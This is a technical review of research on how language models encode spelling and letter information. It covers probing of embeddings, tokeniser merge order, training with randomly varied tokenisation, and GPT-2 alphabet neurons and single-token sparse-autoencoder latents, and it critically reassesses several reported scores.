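A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter token, so a probe for e can beat chance by answering yes for long tokens, without any information about e. Embeddings carry clues to length, since short tokens are more often common function words.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, removed this shortcut by giving tokens that contain a given letter the same length distribution as tokens that don't. They ran the probe with and without this control and reported accuracy over all letters. The table shows their results beside the earlier F1 scores.

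| Model | F1, Kaushal and Mahowald | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Matching the lengths lowers GPT-J's score by four points and BERT's by two. The gap of almost six points between 93.7 and 88.0 exists before any matching, so matching does not explain it. Sato and Sasano attribute that gap to a reporting error. As they read the per-letter graph in Kaushal and Mahowald's earlier paper, the published scores are for the letter z alone, although Kaushal and Mahowald describe them as averages over all 26 letters.

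An average of 93.7 does not fit the graph or its description. MW and JB, who posted a study of GPT-J on the forum LessWrong, read the graph's scores as running from about 83 to 94. Four vowels score no more than 86, so the average would be only 92.8 even if the other 22 letters all scored 94. It is probably several points lower, since Kaushal and Mahowald name just five letters above 93. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Mahowald co-wrote, reports that the best models are wrong "about 10% of the time", which also suggests an average nearer 90.

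The use of different measures probably explains little of the gap, because accuracy and F1 are usually close when there are equal numbers of yes and no cases. For example, a probe that detects 90% of the letters present and gives false alarms for 14% of the tokens without them has an accuracy of 88.0% and an F1 of 88.2. The two studies also trained somewhat different probes, which could account for a few points.

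So 93.7 is almost certainly not the average over the alphabet. It may be the score for z, but J, W, X and Q also score above 93. It is unclear whether the scores for other scripts or the recall figures by position have the same problem. For GPT-J in English, the length-matched 84.0% is the safer number, and it is still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Which letters and in what order

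The words "stop", "spot", "pots" and "tops" have the same letters, so 26 perfect letter-presence probes would give the same outputs for all four. *The “spelling miracle”*, a forum post about GPT-3, also notes that the probes don't test the order of letters or how often each occurs.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested letter order directly in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. They selected tokens made up of a space followed by at least five lowercase letters, including some word fragments such as " immedi". This left about 19,700 tokens for Llama and 6,100 for Amber, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is much smaller than the others'.

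Given three examples of spelling in the prompt, Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly, while Amber managed 58.9%. All four models gave the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but was still above 70% at the fifth.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained MLP probes to predict each of the first five letters from the embedding alone. The first-letter probe was over 80% accurate for every model except Amber, where it did much worse. Accuracy fell steadily with each later letter, and faster than the models' own spelling accuracy. Llama can therefore spell later letters that these probes cannot read from its embeddings.

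This result is compatible with the almost flat recall that Kaushal and Mahowald found across positions, because their probe only had to detect that " cheese" contains an s, not that s is the fifth letter. An embedding that encoded a token's letters but only weakly encoded their order would produce both results.

There is some evidence that models represent letter order beyond the first letter. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each probe with the best of several simple predictors, including one that receives the word's unordered set of letters. In a sentence unrelated to spelling, the last-letter probe beat that baseline in all 16 models, by an average of 31 percentage points. About 73% of this advantage was already present in the embeddings. For the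 first letter, the embeddings accounted for 53 to 56% of the advantage, and the layers added the rest.

Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, found a similar pattern for position without using a probe. They lightly fine-tuned models from the Pythia family to answer yes or no to questions such as whether "drink" starts with "dr". The training examples came from only 200 words, enough to teach the format but few spellings. To check this, they left out all words beginning with a, h, o or v, and scores on substrings beginning with those letters were at most four points lower. They also set aside questions in which the substring was one or more of the word's tokens, because the model could answer those by matching tokens.

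The scores below are F1 for words without prefixes or suffixes, multiplied by 100.

| Substring | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, start of word | 63 | 82 | 95 | 97 |
| One letter, middle | 58 | 68 | 72 | 77 |
| One letter, end | 67 | 77 | 71 | 79 |
| Four letters, start of word | 62 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| Four letters, middle | 57 | 75 | 75 | 83 |
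| Four letters, end | 78 | 87 | 87 | 92 |

The larger models are nearly perfect on initials but much weaker on single letters elsewhere in a word. The smallest model does better on word endings than on beginnings. Many of the substrings it handles best contain "ly", so it may infer them from knowing that the word is an adverb.

Meaningful parts of words are generally easier. For words with a prefix or suffix, Pythia 1B scored 91 on substrings that were prefixes, roots or suffixes and 81 on other substrings. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so these scores show what a model can learn to report with little training, not what it does without fine-tuning.

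### The jump in the middle layers

If later letters are hard to read from the embedding, the layers must make them available before the model writes them. Hiraoka and Inui used the same probes to look for where this happens. For example, to predict the third letter of "token", k, they gave the model its examples followed by "token : t o" and read the hidden state at the "o" after each layer.

The probes were sometimes right in the early layers. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers, then rose sharply and became nearly perfect towards the end. Hiraoka and Inui call the layer with the sharpest rise the "breakthrough". It comes about 45% of the way through the layers in Llama-3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. The rise in Amber was weaker. Separating the letters with slashes instead of spaces left the pattern much the same.

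Near-perfect accuracy in the last layers is unsurprising, because the model is about to output the letter that the probe has to name. The early partial success may not involve the word's spelling, since some letters follow "o" more often than others. The timing of the jump in accuracy is more informative, and the attention weights suggest a cause. For 1,000 correctly spelled tokens, Hiraoka and Inui measured the attention to the word from its own position and later ones, averaged over all heads in a layer. In three of the four models, all but Amber, that attention peaked in the same layer as the jump.

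This is consistent with attention bringing information from the word's position to the position where the model is writing its next letter. The later letters could already be available at the word's own position in layers before the breakthrough, because Hiraoka and Inui probed only the embedding there and probed the layers at the writing position.

Acharya and colleagues probed both the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence and the final token of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. At the final token, the last letter was readable at about 10% of the model's depth, to a similar degree in models of every size. It became readable again past the halfway point, and this second rise was much larger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last-letter probe beat its baseline by more at the word (31 points) than at the final token (26 points). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4,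 it beat its baseline by more at the final token (43 points) than at the word (34 points).

Larger models therefore do more than copy a linearly readable letter from one position to another. They may compute the letter from other information in the word's hidden state, combine several tokens, or convert the letter into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. Acharya and colleagues do not determine which. Word length behaves differently from letters. The probes could not read it from the word's tokens above the baseline, but with three examples in the prompt they read it at the final token with a 38-point advantage.

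Hiraoka and Inui also searched the feed-forward layers for neurons that contribute to spelling. For a neuron with activation $\bar{w}$, they estimated its contribution to the probability *P* of the correct next letter as

$$\text{Attr} = \frac{\bar{w}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, measured at each step how strongly the letter's probability responded, and added up the responses. They kept a neuron for a given letter position if it ranked in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens.

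These neurons clustered in the middle layers and near the end. Those for the first letter were mostly in the middle, and those for later letters mostly near the end. The middle cluster was in roughly the same layers as the breakthrough. The first letter had the most neurons of its own, while the second and third letters shared more of theirs.

When Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 most influential neurons for one position in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and more from the third onwards. They infer that the model relies on the embedding for early letters and on context for later ones. The experiment shows that the neurons matter for spelling, but Hiraoka and Inui report no comparison with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Neurons near the output may also help the model write letters in general, without storing the spelling of any word.

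### Linear directions in GPT-J

Hiraoka and Inui mention in a footnote that they used MLP probes because a linear classifier could not extract the letters from the embeddings. MW and JB had found that linear probes could do this for GPT-J. Their linear probes for letter presence scored almost as well as Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs, and linear probes for the first letter did even better.

The two studies used different models and tasks. MW and JB trained one yes/no probe per letter on GPT-J's 46,893 alphabetic tokens. Hiraoka and Inui used a single classifier to choose among 26 letters at a fixed position, with fewer than half as many tokens for Llama. They give no scores or training details for the linear version, so it is hard to tell why it failed. The failure probably doesn't mean that newer models lack linear letter information, because Acharya and colleagues found it in the embeddings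 of all 16 models they tested, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

MW and JB predicted a token's first letter by finding which of their 26 first-letter probes had the direction with the highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) to the token's embedding. This method was right for 98.7% of the tokens, compared with 96.7% for GPT-J itself when given two examples in a prompt. The 98.7% may be somewhat too high because it covers all the alphabetic tokens, apparently including those used to train the probes.

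Even an accurate probe may respond to something other than the letter. Kaushal and Mahowald's probe for y, for example, was most confident about "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically", so it may partly have been detecting adverbs. To test whether GPT-J uses the first-letter directions, MW and JB changed the embeddings and asked the model for the first letter again. For an embedding *e* and the direction *d* of its first letter, scaled to length 1, they computed

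$$e' = e - k\,(e \cdot d)\,d$$

This is ordinary ablation of a direction when *k* = 1, while *k* = 2 reverses the sign of the embedding's component along that direction.

| *k* | Wrong first letter, GPT-J (%) | Wrong first letter, cosine comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 97.5 |

Ablating the direction barely affected GPT-J. One reason may be that most embeddings point slightly away from the other 25 letter directions, so a similarity of zero is often still the highest. But GPT-J also withstood stronger changes. On average, the cosine comparison failed at about a quarter of the *k* needed to make GPT-J fail, and for " contact" the model still answered C at *k* = 29. It must have information about initials beyond these 26 directions.

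The wrong answers were mostly letters from the same token. As *k* increased, GPT-J's answer first changed to the token's second letter in 42% of cases, to the third in 24% and to the fourth in 11%. A first-letter direction also seems to respond, more weakly, to the same letter later in a token. Such an embedding would make it easy to detect whether a letter is present but hard to read its exact position, which matches the MLP probe results.

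MW and JB also ran three trials on each of 100 tokens, adding the direction of a random wrong letter to the token each time. GPT-J gave the added letter as the first letter in 94% of the 300 trials. Most failures involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probe vectors were the shortest, and correcting for vector length raised the success rate to 98%.

To check that they had not damaged the embeddings, they asked the model to define the altered words. With the direction for M added, GPT-J answered that " body" begins with M but still defined it as the physical structure of a living organism. It defined other words less accurately. With the direction for V added, it defined "artisan" as a person who lives in a rural area and works in the fields. At half the strength, the definitions stayed accurate but the first letter almost never changed. At double strength, the first letter nearly always changed but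 the definitions were badly wrong. Large shifts in random directions also ruined the definitions.

The additions show that GPT-J uses these directions when a prompt asks for a first letter, but not whether it uses them when writing ordinary text. MW and JB did not run the same experiment for second or later letters.

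## Training experiments on where spelling knowledge comes from

Probing can show that an embedding contains letter information, but not how that information got there. To investigate this, researchers change the training text or the tokeniser, train a new model and probe its embeddings.

### Grammar and inconsistent cuts

Kaushal and Mahowald proposed two sources of letter information. One is grammar, because English spelling partly depends on part of speech. About 85% of adverbs contain a y, compared with roughly 12% of all words, and most plural nouns end in s. Knowing a word's part of speech helps a model predict text, so the word's embedding reflects it, and a probe could use it to guess letters.

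To find out how good such guesses are, Kaushal and Mahowald trained letter probes on grammatical labels instead of embeddings. They got one set of labels from SpaCy, a standard language-processing program that tags each word's part of speech and marks names of people, places and so on. Because SpaCy works on whole words, they also trained their own tagger, which computes label probabilities from GPT-J's embedding of a token.

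The probes had an average F1 of 52.3 with SpaCy's labels and 61.2 with the tagger's, compared with 49.7 for randomly assigned labels. As expected, s and y were among the easiest letters, at 66.8 and 64.9 with the tagger, while q scored only 53.5. With GPT-J's full embeddings, even the hardest letters scored at least 83, so grammar explains only a small part of what the embeddings contain about spelling. Grammar's role may be even smaller than the 61.2 suggests, because the tagger takes the embedding as input and its probabilities could carry spelling information unrelated to grammar.

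The other proposed source is the tokeniser's inconsistency. GPT-J's tokeniser cuts forms of the same word in very different ways:

| String | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " dictionary" | " dictionary" |
| "dictionary" | d · ictionary |
| " dictionaries" | " diction" · aries |
| "dictionaries" | d · iction · aries |
| "dicionary" (misspelled) | d · icion · ary |

It helps a model to treat different tokenisations of a word as forms of the same word. The model could memorise each connection separately, but learning how the tokens are spelled also works for tokenisations that never occurred in training. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on, for 466 common words of at least eight letters and found an average of 213 tokenisations per word. Capitals and context account for about 13, and misspellings and other variants probably account for the rest.

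They then tested whether more variation in how words are split leads to more letter information. They used CBOW, an older method that needs much less computation than a transformer and learns a vector for each token by predicting it from its neighbours. They trained it on 1.1 billion characters of text from the Pile. For a set share of the words, they replaced GPT-J's usual split with a random choice among the valid ways to split the word in two. For example, "schematics" might become schema · tics instead of sche · mat · ics.

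| Tokens | Share of words cut randomly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's | 0% | 63.2 |
| GPT-J's | 5% | 66.0 |
| GPT-J's | 10% | 65.6 |
| GPT-J's | 20% | 64.2 |
| GPT-J's | 50% | 62.3 |

A little variation raised the score by almost three points, but a lot lowered it. Kaushal and Mahowald suspect that in such a small corpus, too much variation leaves too few examples of each token. The differences are small but held up across repeated runs. But CBOW ignores word order, so the experiment does not show that transformers learn letters this way.

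### Letter information from random text

Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a 12-layer transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 13 billion tokens of filtered web text. Their length-matched letter probe scored 66.7% on the model's embeddings, where guessing gives 50%. The score had already reached 61.4% at the first of five checkpoints. Letters were easiest to detect in tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) and hardest in tokens of seven or more (62.3%).

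Sato and Sasano then altered the text in two ways and retrained the model on each version, both with BPE and with whole words as tokens.

| Training text | Example | BPE (%) | Whole words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | she dreams she is dreaming | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| A fixed random string for each vocabulary item | wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Every letter random | xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez | 58.2 | 50.0 |

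In the version with fixed strings, "she" becomes "wij" everywhere. The sentences keep their grammar and meaning, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look alike. In the fully random version, even the two occurrences of "she" differ, and only the spaces, capitals and word lengths stay the same.

A model with whole-word tokens cannot learn spelling from how words are split into tokens. Its score of 61.2% must therefore come from connections between how words are spelled and how the text uses them. Replacing words with fixed random strings breaks those connections, and the score falls 11 points, to chance. But the replacement also garbles alphabetical lists and passages that spell words out, so the drop does not show which connections matter.

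The 58.2% for BPE on random letters is harder to explain. Sato and Sasano expected about 50%, because this text has no words, grammar or spelling rules from which a model could learn about letters, so the tokeniser is the only remaining source of that knowledge.

### How merge order reveals letters

Sato and Sasano trace the effect to the order of BPE's merge rules. They illustrate it with the string " abcd" and two tokenisers that differ in whether the rule b + c or the rule c + d comes first:

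| Step | b + c first | c + d first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ␣ · a · b · c · d | ␣ · a · b · c · d |
| Join ␣ + a | ␣a · b · c · d | ␣a · b · c · d |
| Apply the earlier of the two rules | ␣a · bc · d | ␣a · b · cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | ␣a · bcd | ␣ab · cd |

The letters abcd become a + bcd in one case and ab + cd in the other. A tokeniser with an early rule for merging b and c rarely splits them, so a token that starts with c rarely follows one that ends in b, even though c follows b in the random text as often as any other letter does.

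A token's final letter affects which tokens are likely to follow it. Tokens that end in b tend to be followed by similar tokens, so training a model to predict the next token encourages it to give those ending in b similar embeddings. A probe can then detect the b. When every token is a whole word, no words are split, and the probe's score stays at 50.0%.

BPE does worse on the fixed strings (53.8%) than on random letters, probably because it cuts the fixed strings into fewer pieces. They recur, so the tokeniser can learn many of them as single tokens. Long random strings rarely recur and have to be cut into short pieces.

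To test merge order on its own, Sato and Sasano built a tokeniser by hand. Its vocabulary has 36,556 items, covering every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a space in front. Each item is always built the same way, so "abc" comes from ab + c, and " def" from ␣d + ef. Merge rules that build the same kind of item are in random order, so their order does not depend on English.

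After nanoGPT was trained on random text split by this tokeniser, the probe scored 62.4%. For a second training run, every token in the split text was replaced with a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space, and the score fell to 50.1%. The letters were random in both runs, but the merge rules determined which tokens occurred next to each other only in the first, so merge order by itself can give a model information about letters.

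The scores in the first run depended heavily on where in the token the letter was:

| Position of the letter | Token that starts a word (%) | Token inside a word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49.8 | 73.8 |
| Second | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Third | 90.6 | 72.5 |

Letters next to a cut were the easiest to detect. To cut the letters pqxrs inside a word into pqx · rs, the tokeniser must first have joined p to q and r to s, with x left over. This requires the rule r + s to come before x + r, so whether "rs" can follow depends on x. Sato and Sasano also counted the letter pairs on either side of each cut and found that cuts separated pairs with late rules more often than pairs with early ones.

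This tokeniser always starts by joining a word's first letter to the space before it, so merge order gave the model no information about initials. Probes usually read initials more accurately than other letters from the embeddings of larger models, so those models must get at least some of their information about initials from something other than merge order.

### Spelling rules inside words

Real words also restrict which letters can occur together. English words rarely start with "ck", and "tch" tends to follow a short vowel, as in "catch". A model that sees one piece of a word can therefore narrow down the letters in the next piece.

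To study this without merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary English words into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became ent · erp · ris · e. The probe scored 50.1% on pieces that start a word and 80.3% on later ones. For a model trained with BPE, the corresponding scores on tokens of up to three letters were 75.3% and 86.2%.

Sato and Sasano attribute the 30-point gap between the two kinds of three-letter piece to spelling constraints, because only the later pieces have another piece before them. They attribute the 25-point gap between 50.1% and 75.3% to merge rules.

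Both attributions are doubtful. The piece "ent" is followed by "erp", and spelling should limit both what can follow "ent" and what can precede "erp". With the hand-built tokeniser, the letter just before the next token was the easiest to detect. Word-initial pieces include whole words such as "the", so it is odd that they scored no better than chance when whole-word tokens reached 61.2%. BPE also differs from the three-letter method in more than its merge rules. It keeps common long words whole, so its short tokens appear in different contexts.

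The 80.3% result still shows that a model can learn a lot about letters without any merge rules. The number of points each source contributes is much less certain.

### Meaning, inflection and explicit spelling

Sato and Sasano also measured two sources that don't depend on how words are split into tokens. One is the loose connection between sound and meaning in groups such as "slip", "slide" and "slope". If these words have similar embeddings, a probe for l may identify the group without detecting l in general.

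To prevent this, they grouped the words by the letter before the l and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data, so a probe tested on words with "sl" had seen no such words in training. This lowered the whole-word score from 61.2% to 57.3%. Grouping by the letter after the target lowered it to 57.8%. Some of the drop may instead come from keeping forms such as "slip" and "slipping" together, which grouping also does.

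The other source is word endings. Sato and Sasano reduced all words in the training text to their dictionary forms, so that "walked" became "walk", and got 58.2%. Removing endings such as *-ly* and *-tion* as well gave 57.3%. They report these as drops of 3.0 and 3.9 points from the whole-word score. But in one passage they describe the experiments as using whole words, and in another as using BPE. If they used BPE, the results should be compared with the BPE score of 66.7%, and the drops are 8.5 and 9.4 points.

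All these results come from small models and English text. Sato and Sasano leave open whether larger models such as GPT-J rely on the same sources. They also could not rule out that their models learned some letters directly, from word lists or explanations of spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald had argued that alphabetical lists would mostly teach first letters, and their probes detected second letters almost as well as first letters. This evidence makes such lists an unlikely main source but doesn't exclude them.

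Developers may also have trained recent chatbots on spelling questions. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence of explicit training on the number of r's in "strawberry". In its tests from November 2025, leading models answered the standard question correctly but made mistakes on slight variations, such as a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. These few screenshots are anecdotal, but they are a reason not to treat a correct answer to a famous question as a sign of general spelling knowledge.

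### When character skills appear

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) studies how long a model takes to learn letter tasks. It argues that ordinary text contains little direct information about spelling, because writers have no reason to mention letters that readers can see.

Researchers trained small transformers on 19 editing tasks, 12 of which involve letters, such as removing a letter or reversing each word. Each vocabulary consisted of single characters and between 256 and 32,768 random strings, which were all four, all six or all eight letters long. Each input contained 16 of these strings. If the task was to remove r from the single token "qrtb", the correct output was "qtb" in three single-letter tokens. The models had to work out the letters in each token from many such examples.

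Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer strings. The table shows how many training steps models needed with four-letter strings to pass 0.5% accuracy, the point at which Cosma and colleagues count a skill as having emerged.

| Model parameters | 8,192 strings | 16,384 strings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | over 750,000 | over 750,000 |
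| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

To explain the delay, they borrow a theory about how models learn the properties of concepts. The theory treats tokens and letters as points in a network, with a link between each token and every letter it contains. The model learns links one by one, and its general ability appears abruptly once enough of them connect the network. For a vocabulary of *V* strings with *K* letters each, the number of training steps should grow in proportion to

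$$\sqrt{V \cdot K}$$

Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the steps by about 1.41, which is close to the table's ratios of 1.44 and 1.36. This does not prove the explanation, since other theories might predict similar growth.

Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring, because an answer counts only if every character is right. An answer of sixteen four-letter strings has 64 letters. If errors were independent, a model that got each letter right 90% of the time would give a perfect answer 0.1% of the time. At 95% per letter, this would rise to 4%, and at 99%, to 53%. Steady progress on single letters would therefore look like a late jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which more lenient measures began to rise at the same point. Sato and Sasano's probe, which tests one letter at a time, improved early and gradually.

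Cosma and colleagues made learning much faster by adding a 1-million-parameter network that lets each token attend to its own characters. The 10-million-parameter model then needed 77,000 steps with 8,192 strings and 110,000 with 16,384. When they trained on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the plain model failed to learn the letter tasks, while the one with the added network made clear progress.

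These models were trained only on the editing tasks, not on predicting ordinary text. Random strings also have no grammar, spelling rules or overlapping fragments. The experiments therefore leave out most of the sources of spelling knowledge that Sato and Sasano identified, so a model trained on real text may learn letters sooner.

### Training with varied tokenisation

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested whether training transformers on text split into tokens in varied ways improves their letter skills. Their method starts from the ordinary tokenisation, then repeatedly picks a random token and, where possible, replaces it with two smaller vocabulary items that spell the same string. For example, "example" may become exam · ple, and a later step may split "exam" again. The number of attempts is usually 10% of the number of tokens. Because the whole and split versions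 occur in the same contexts, training encourages the model to treat them as equivalent.

Sims and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on English web text with GPT-2's tokeniser. One model used ordinary tokenisation, one used random splits, and one used BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips merge rules. They then fine-tuned each model with ordinary tokenisation on 10,000 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words has the most n's or which ends in "ad".

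The model trained with random splits quickly became nearly perfect, while the ordinary model never reached high accuracy and the BPE-dropout model scored between them. The training and test questions drew words from the same list of 1,000, so a model could learn their letters during fine-tuning, but this was true for all three models. The model trained with random splits was also almost perfect on questions about substrings of lengths not seen in fine-tuning. The random splits did not reduce scores on standard language benchmarks.

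A 275-million-parameter model with a different design benefited similarly. Random splits also worked when introduced late in training: after 30,000 ordinary steps, 2,000 more with random splits were enough for near-perfect scores on the questions, while 2,000 more ordinary steps were not. GPT-2 also improved considerably after 7,000 extra steps with splits.

Sims and colleagues compared the models' hidden states for different cuts of the same word. In the model trained with splits, these states moved closer together from layer to layer, which did not happen in the ordinary model. Varied cuts can teach a small transformer about letters, as Kaushal and Mahowald had proposed. It is still unclear how much an ordinary model learns from the variation that already exists in its text.

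Larger models may not need the extra variation to answer these questions. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*) repeated the experiment with a 50-million-parameter model and again found a large benefit. However, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained only on ordinary tokenisation, learned to answer the same kind of question from fine-tuning alone. But its accuracy fell by 29.8% when they split the test questions at random. Fine-tuning on randomly split text made the model much less sensitive to how text was split, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary tokenisation.

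They also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ten solved examples in the prompt. It answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with ordinary cuts and 72.3% when the question was heavily split. With moderate random splits in the examples, the scores rose to 87.0% and 80.2%. The model's weights did not change, so the split examples cannot have permanently taught it any spellings. They probably helped it use letter information it already had.

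## Neurons and sparse features that respond to a letter or a token

Researchers can start from a single neuron or SAE latent and look at which inputs activate it, instead of choosing a property and training a probe for it. A few of these units respond to a letter, and many more respond to a single token.

### Alphabet neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across training runs. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differ only in their random starting weights. They correlated the activations of each neuron in the first copy with those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of text.

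For each neuron *i*, they took its best match in each other copy *m*, subtracted a baseline and averaged the results:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with a real neuron *j*, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. If a mixture matches neuron *i* as well as any real neuron does, the other copy may have the same information, but not in a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation ϱ is above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 is universal. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first copy were universal.

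They sorted these neurons with several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes/no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and computes how much of the variance in the neuron's activation *v* the label *y* explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

β is the share of tokens with the label "yes". The result is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if it explains none of the variance.

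The most common type was the unigram neuron, which activates almost only when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. Alphabet neurons, a special case, activate most strongly on a single-letter token, such as "c", and next most strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters, and some of these letters had several near-duplicate neurons.

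The other eight letters may have alphabet neurons that fall short of the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to five copies of GPT-2 Small. Late in training, 11.3% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The number of letters found to have alphabet neurons would probably change with the threshold too.

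Unigram neurons also differ in how they respond to the same string in different places. The string "on", for example, can be a whole word, the start of a word or part of its middle. When Gurnee and colleagues separated these cases, some near-duplicate neurons for the same string responded differently across them. The token "on" has the same embedding whether it ends "lesson" or stands alone after a bracket, so a neuron that distinguishes the two must use information from earlier tokens. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they add information that does not fit in the embedding.

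It is less clear that alphabet neurons are first-letter features. They respond more weakly to words than to the letter itself, and no one has reported the effect of switching them off individually. MW and JB found that GPT-J's embeddings for tokens with the same initial share a direction. If GPT-2's embeddings do too, a neuron for the token "c" would respond a little to " cheese" even if the model did not use that response.

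Nandan and colleagues switched off universal neurons as a group. This changed GPT-2 Small's predictions considerably, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that switching off all the other neurons had very little effect. This is hard to believe because those make up about 95% of the feed-forward neurons, so they may have used a smaller control group. Either way, the experiment does not separate the effect of letter neurons from that of the other universal neurons.

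A neuron's output vector shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the later layers whose effect depends on how a token is written. One lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Another raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, which favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

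### Counting single-token latents

SAEs contain many latents that respond to one word. These matter for research on letters, partly because a latent for " cheese" can activate in place of a first-letter latent on that word, a problem called absorption. The largest count so far is in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 3.9 million latents from published SAEs for six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 9B.

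For each latent, they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations, $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$, and computed two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

The gap ratio measures how far the top activation exceeds the next one. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent token fills, ignoring capitals and leading spaces. In practice, the researchers also counted inflected forms, such as "follow" and "followed", as the same token. A latent qualifies if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token begins with a space, which they treat as marking a complete word.

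Suppose a latent activates at 10 on " cheese" and at most 6 on anything else, and forms of "cheese" fill 14 of the 20 places. Its gap is 0.4 and its purity is 0.7, so it qualifies. A latent that activates at 10 on both " cheese" and " Cheese" has a gap of zero and fails, although it fits the idea of a single-token latent just as well. The published purity values include 0.64 and 0.81, which are not multiples of 1/20, so some values must come from a different calculation.

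GPT-2 Small has 364 latents that qualify. Of these, 331 (91%) are in the first layer, 17 are in the second, and no other layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues sort them into 138 proper nouns, 87 verbs, 76 concrete nouns, 41 adjectives and 22 function words. Their examples include latents for "triangle", "Manhattan" and "climbing".

The reported prevalence of 1.48% is misleading because it divides the 364 latents counted across all twelve layers by 24,576, the number of latents in one layer. Those 364 are 0.12% of all 294,912 latents. In the first layer alone, the share is 1.35%.

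The count depends heavily on the definition:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Leading space required | Latents in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 |

The number of qualifying latents also depends on the data. When Cho and colleagues exported the activations again, 219 latents qualified with the top five tokens and 164 with the top ten. The count fell as they added tokens, so going from ten to twenty should not raise it to 364. They note that the 364 comes from an older export and is not directly comparable.

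### Fragments, letters and bytes

Without the leading-space condition, the count rises from 364 to 4,227, so more than nine in ten of these latents have a top token that does not begin with a space. Cho and colleagues do not break these latents down by type of token. A token without a leading space may be a word-internal fragment, such as "ily", but it may also be a digit, a punctuation mark, a single letter, a byte or a whole word after a bracket. The condition also lets through some fragments, such as " ver", which begins with a space and would count as a complete word.

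In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) labelled the first 21 latents of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, from the same published set that Cho and colleagues used. They labelled nine of these latents with a single token or word each: "Pier", "in", "recipe", "told", "example", "With", "L", "Ste" and "Ļ".

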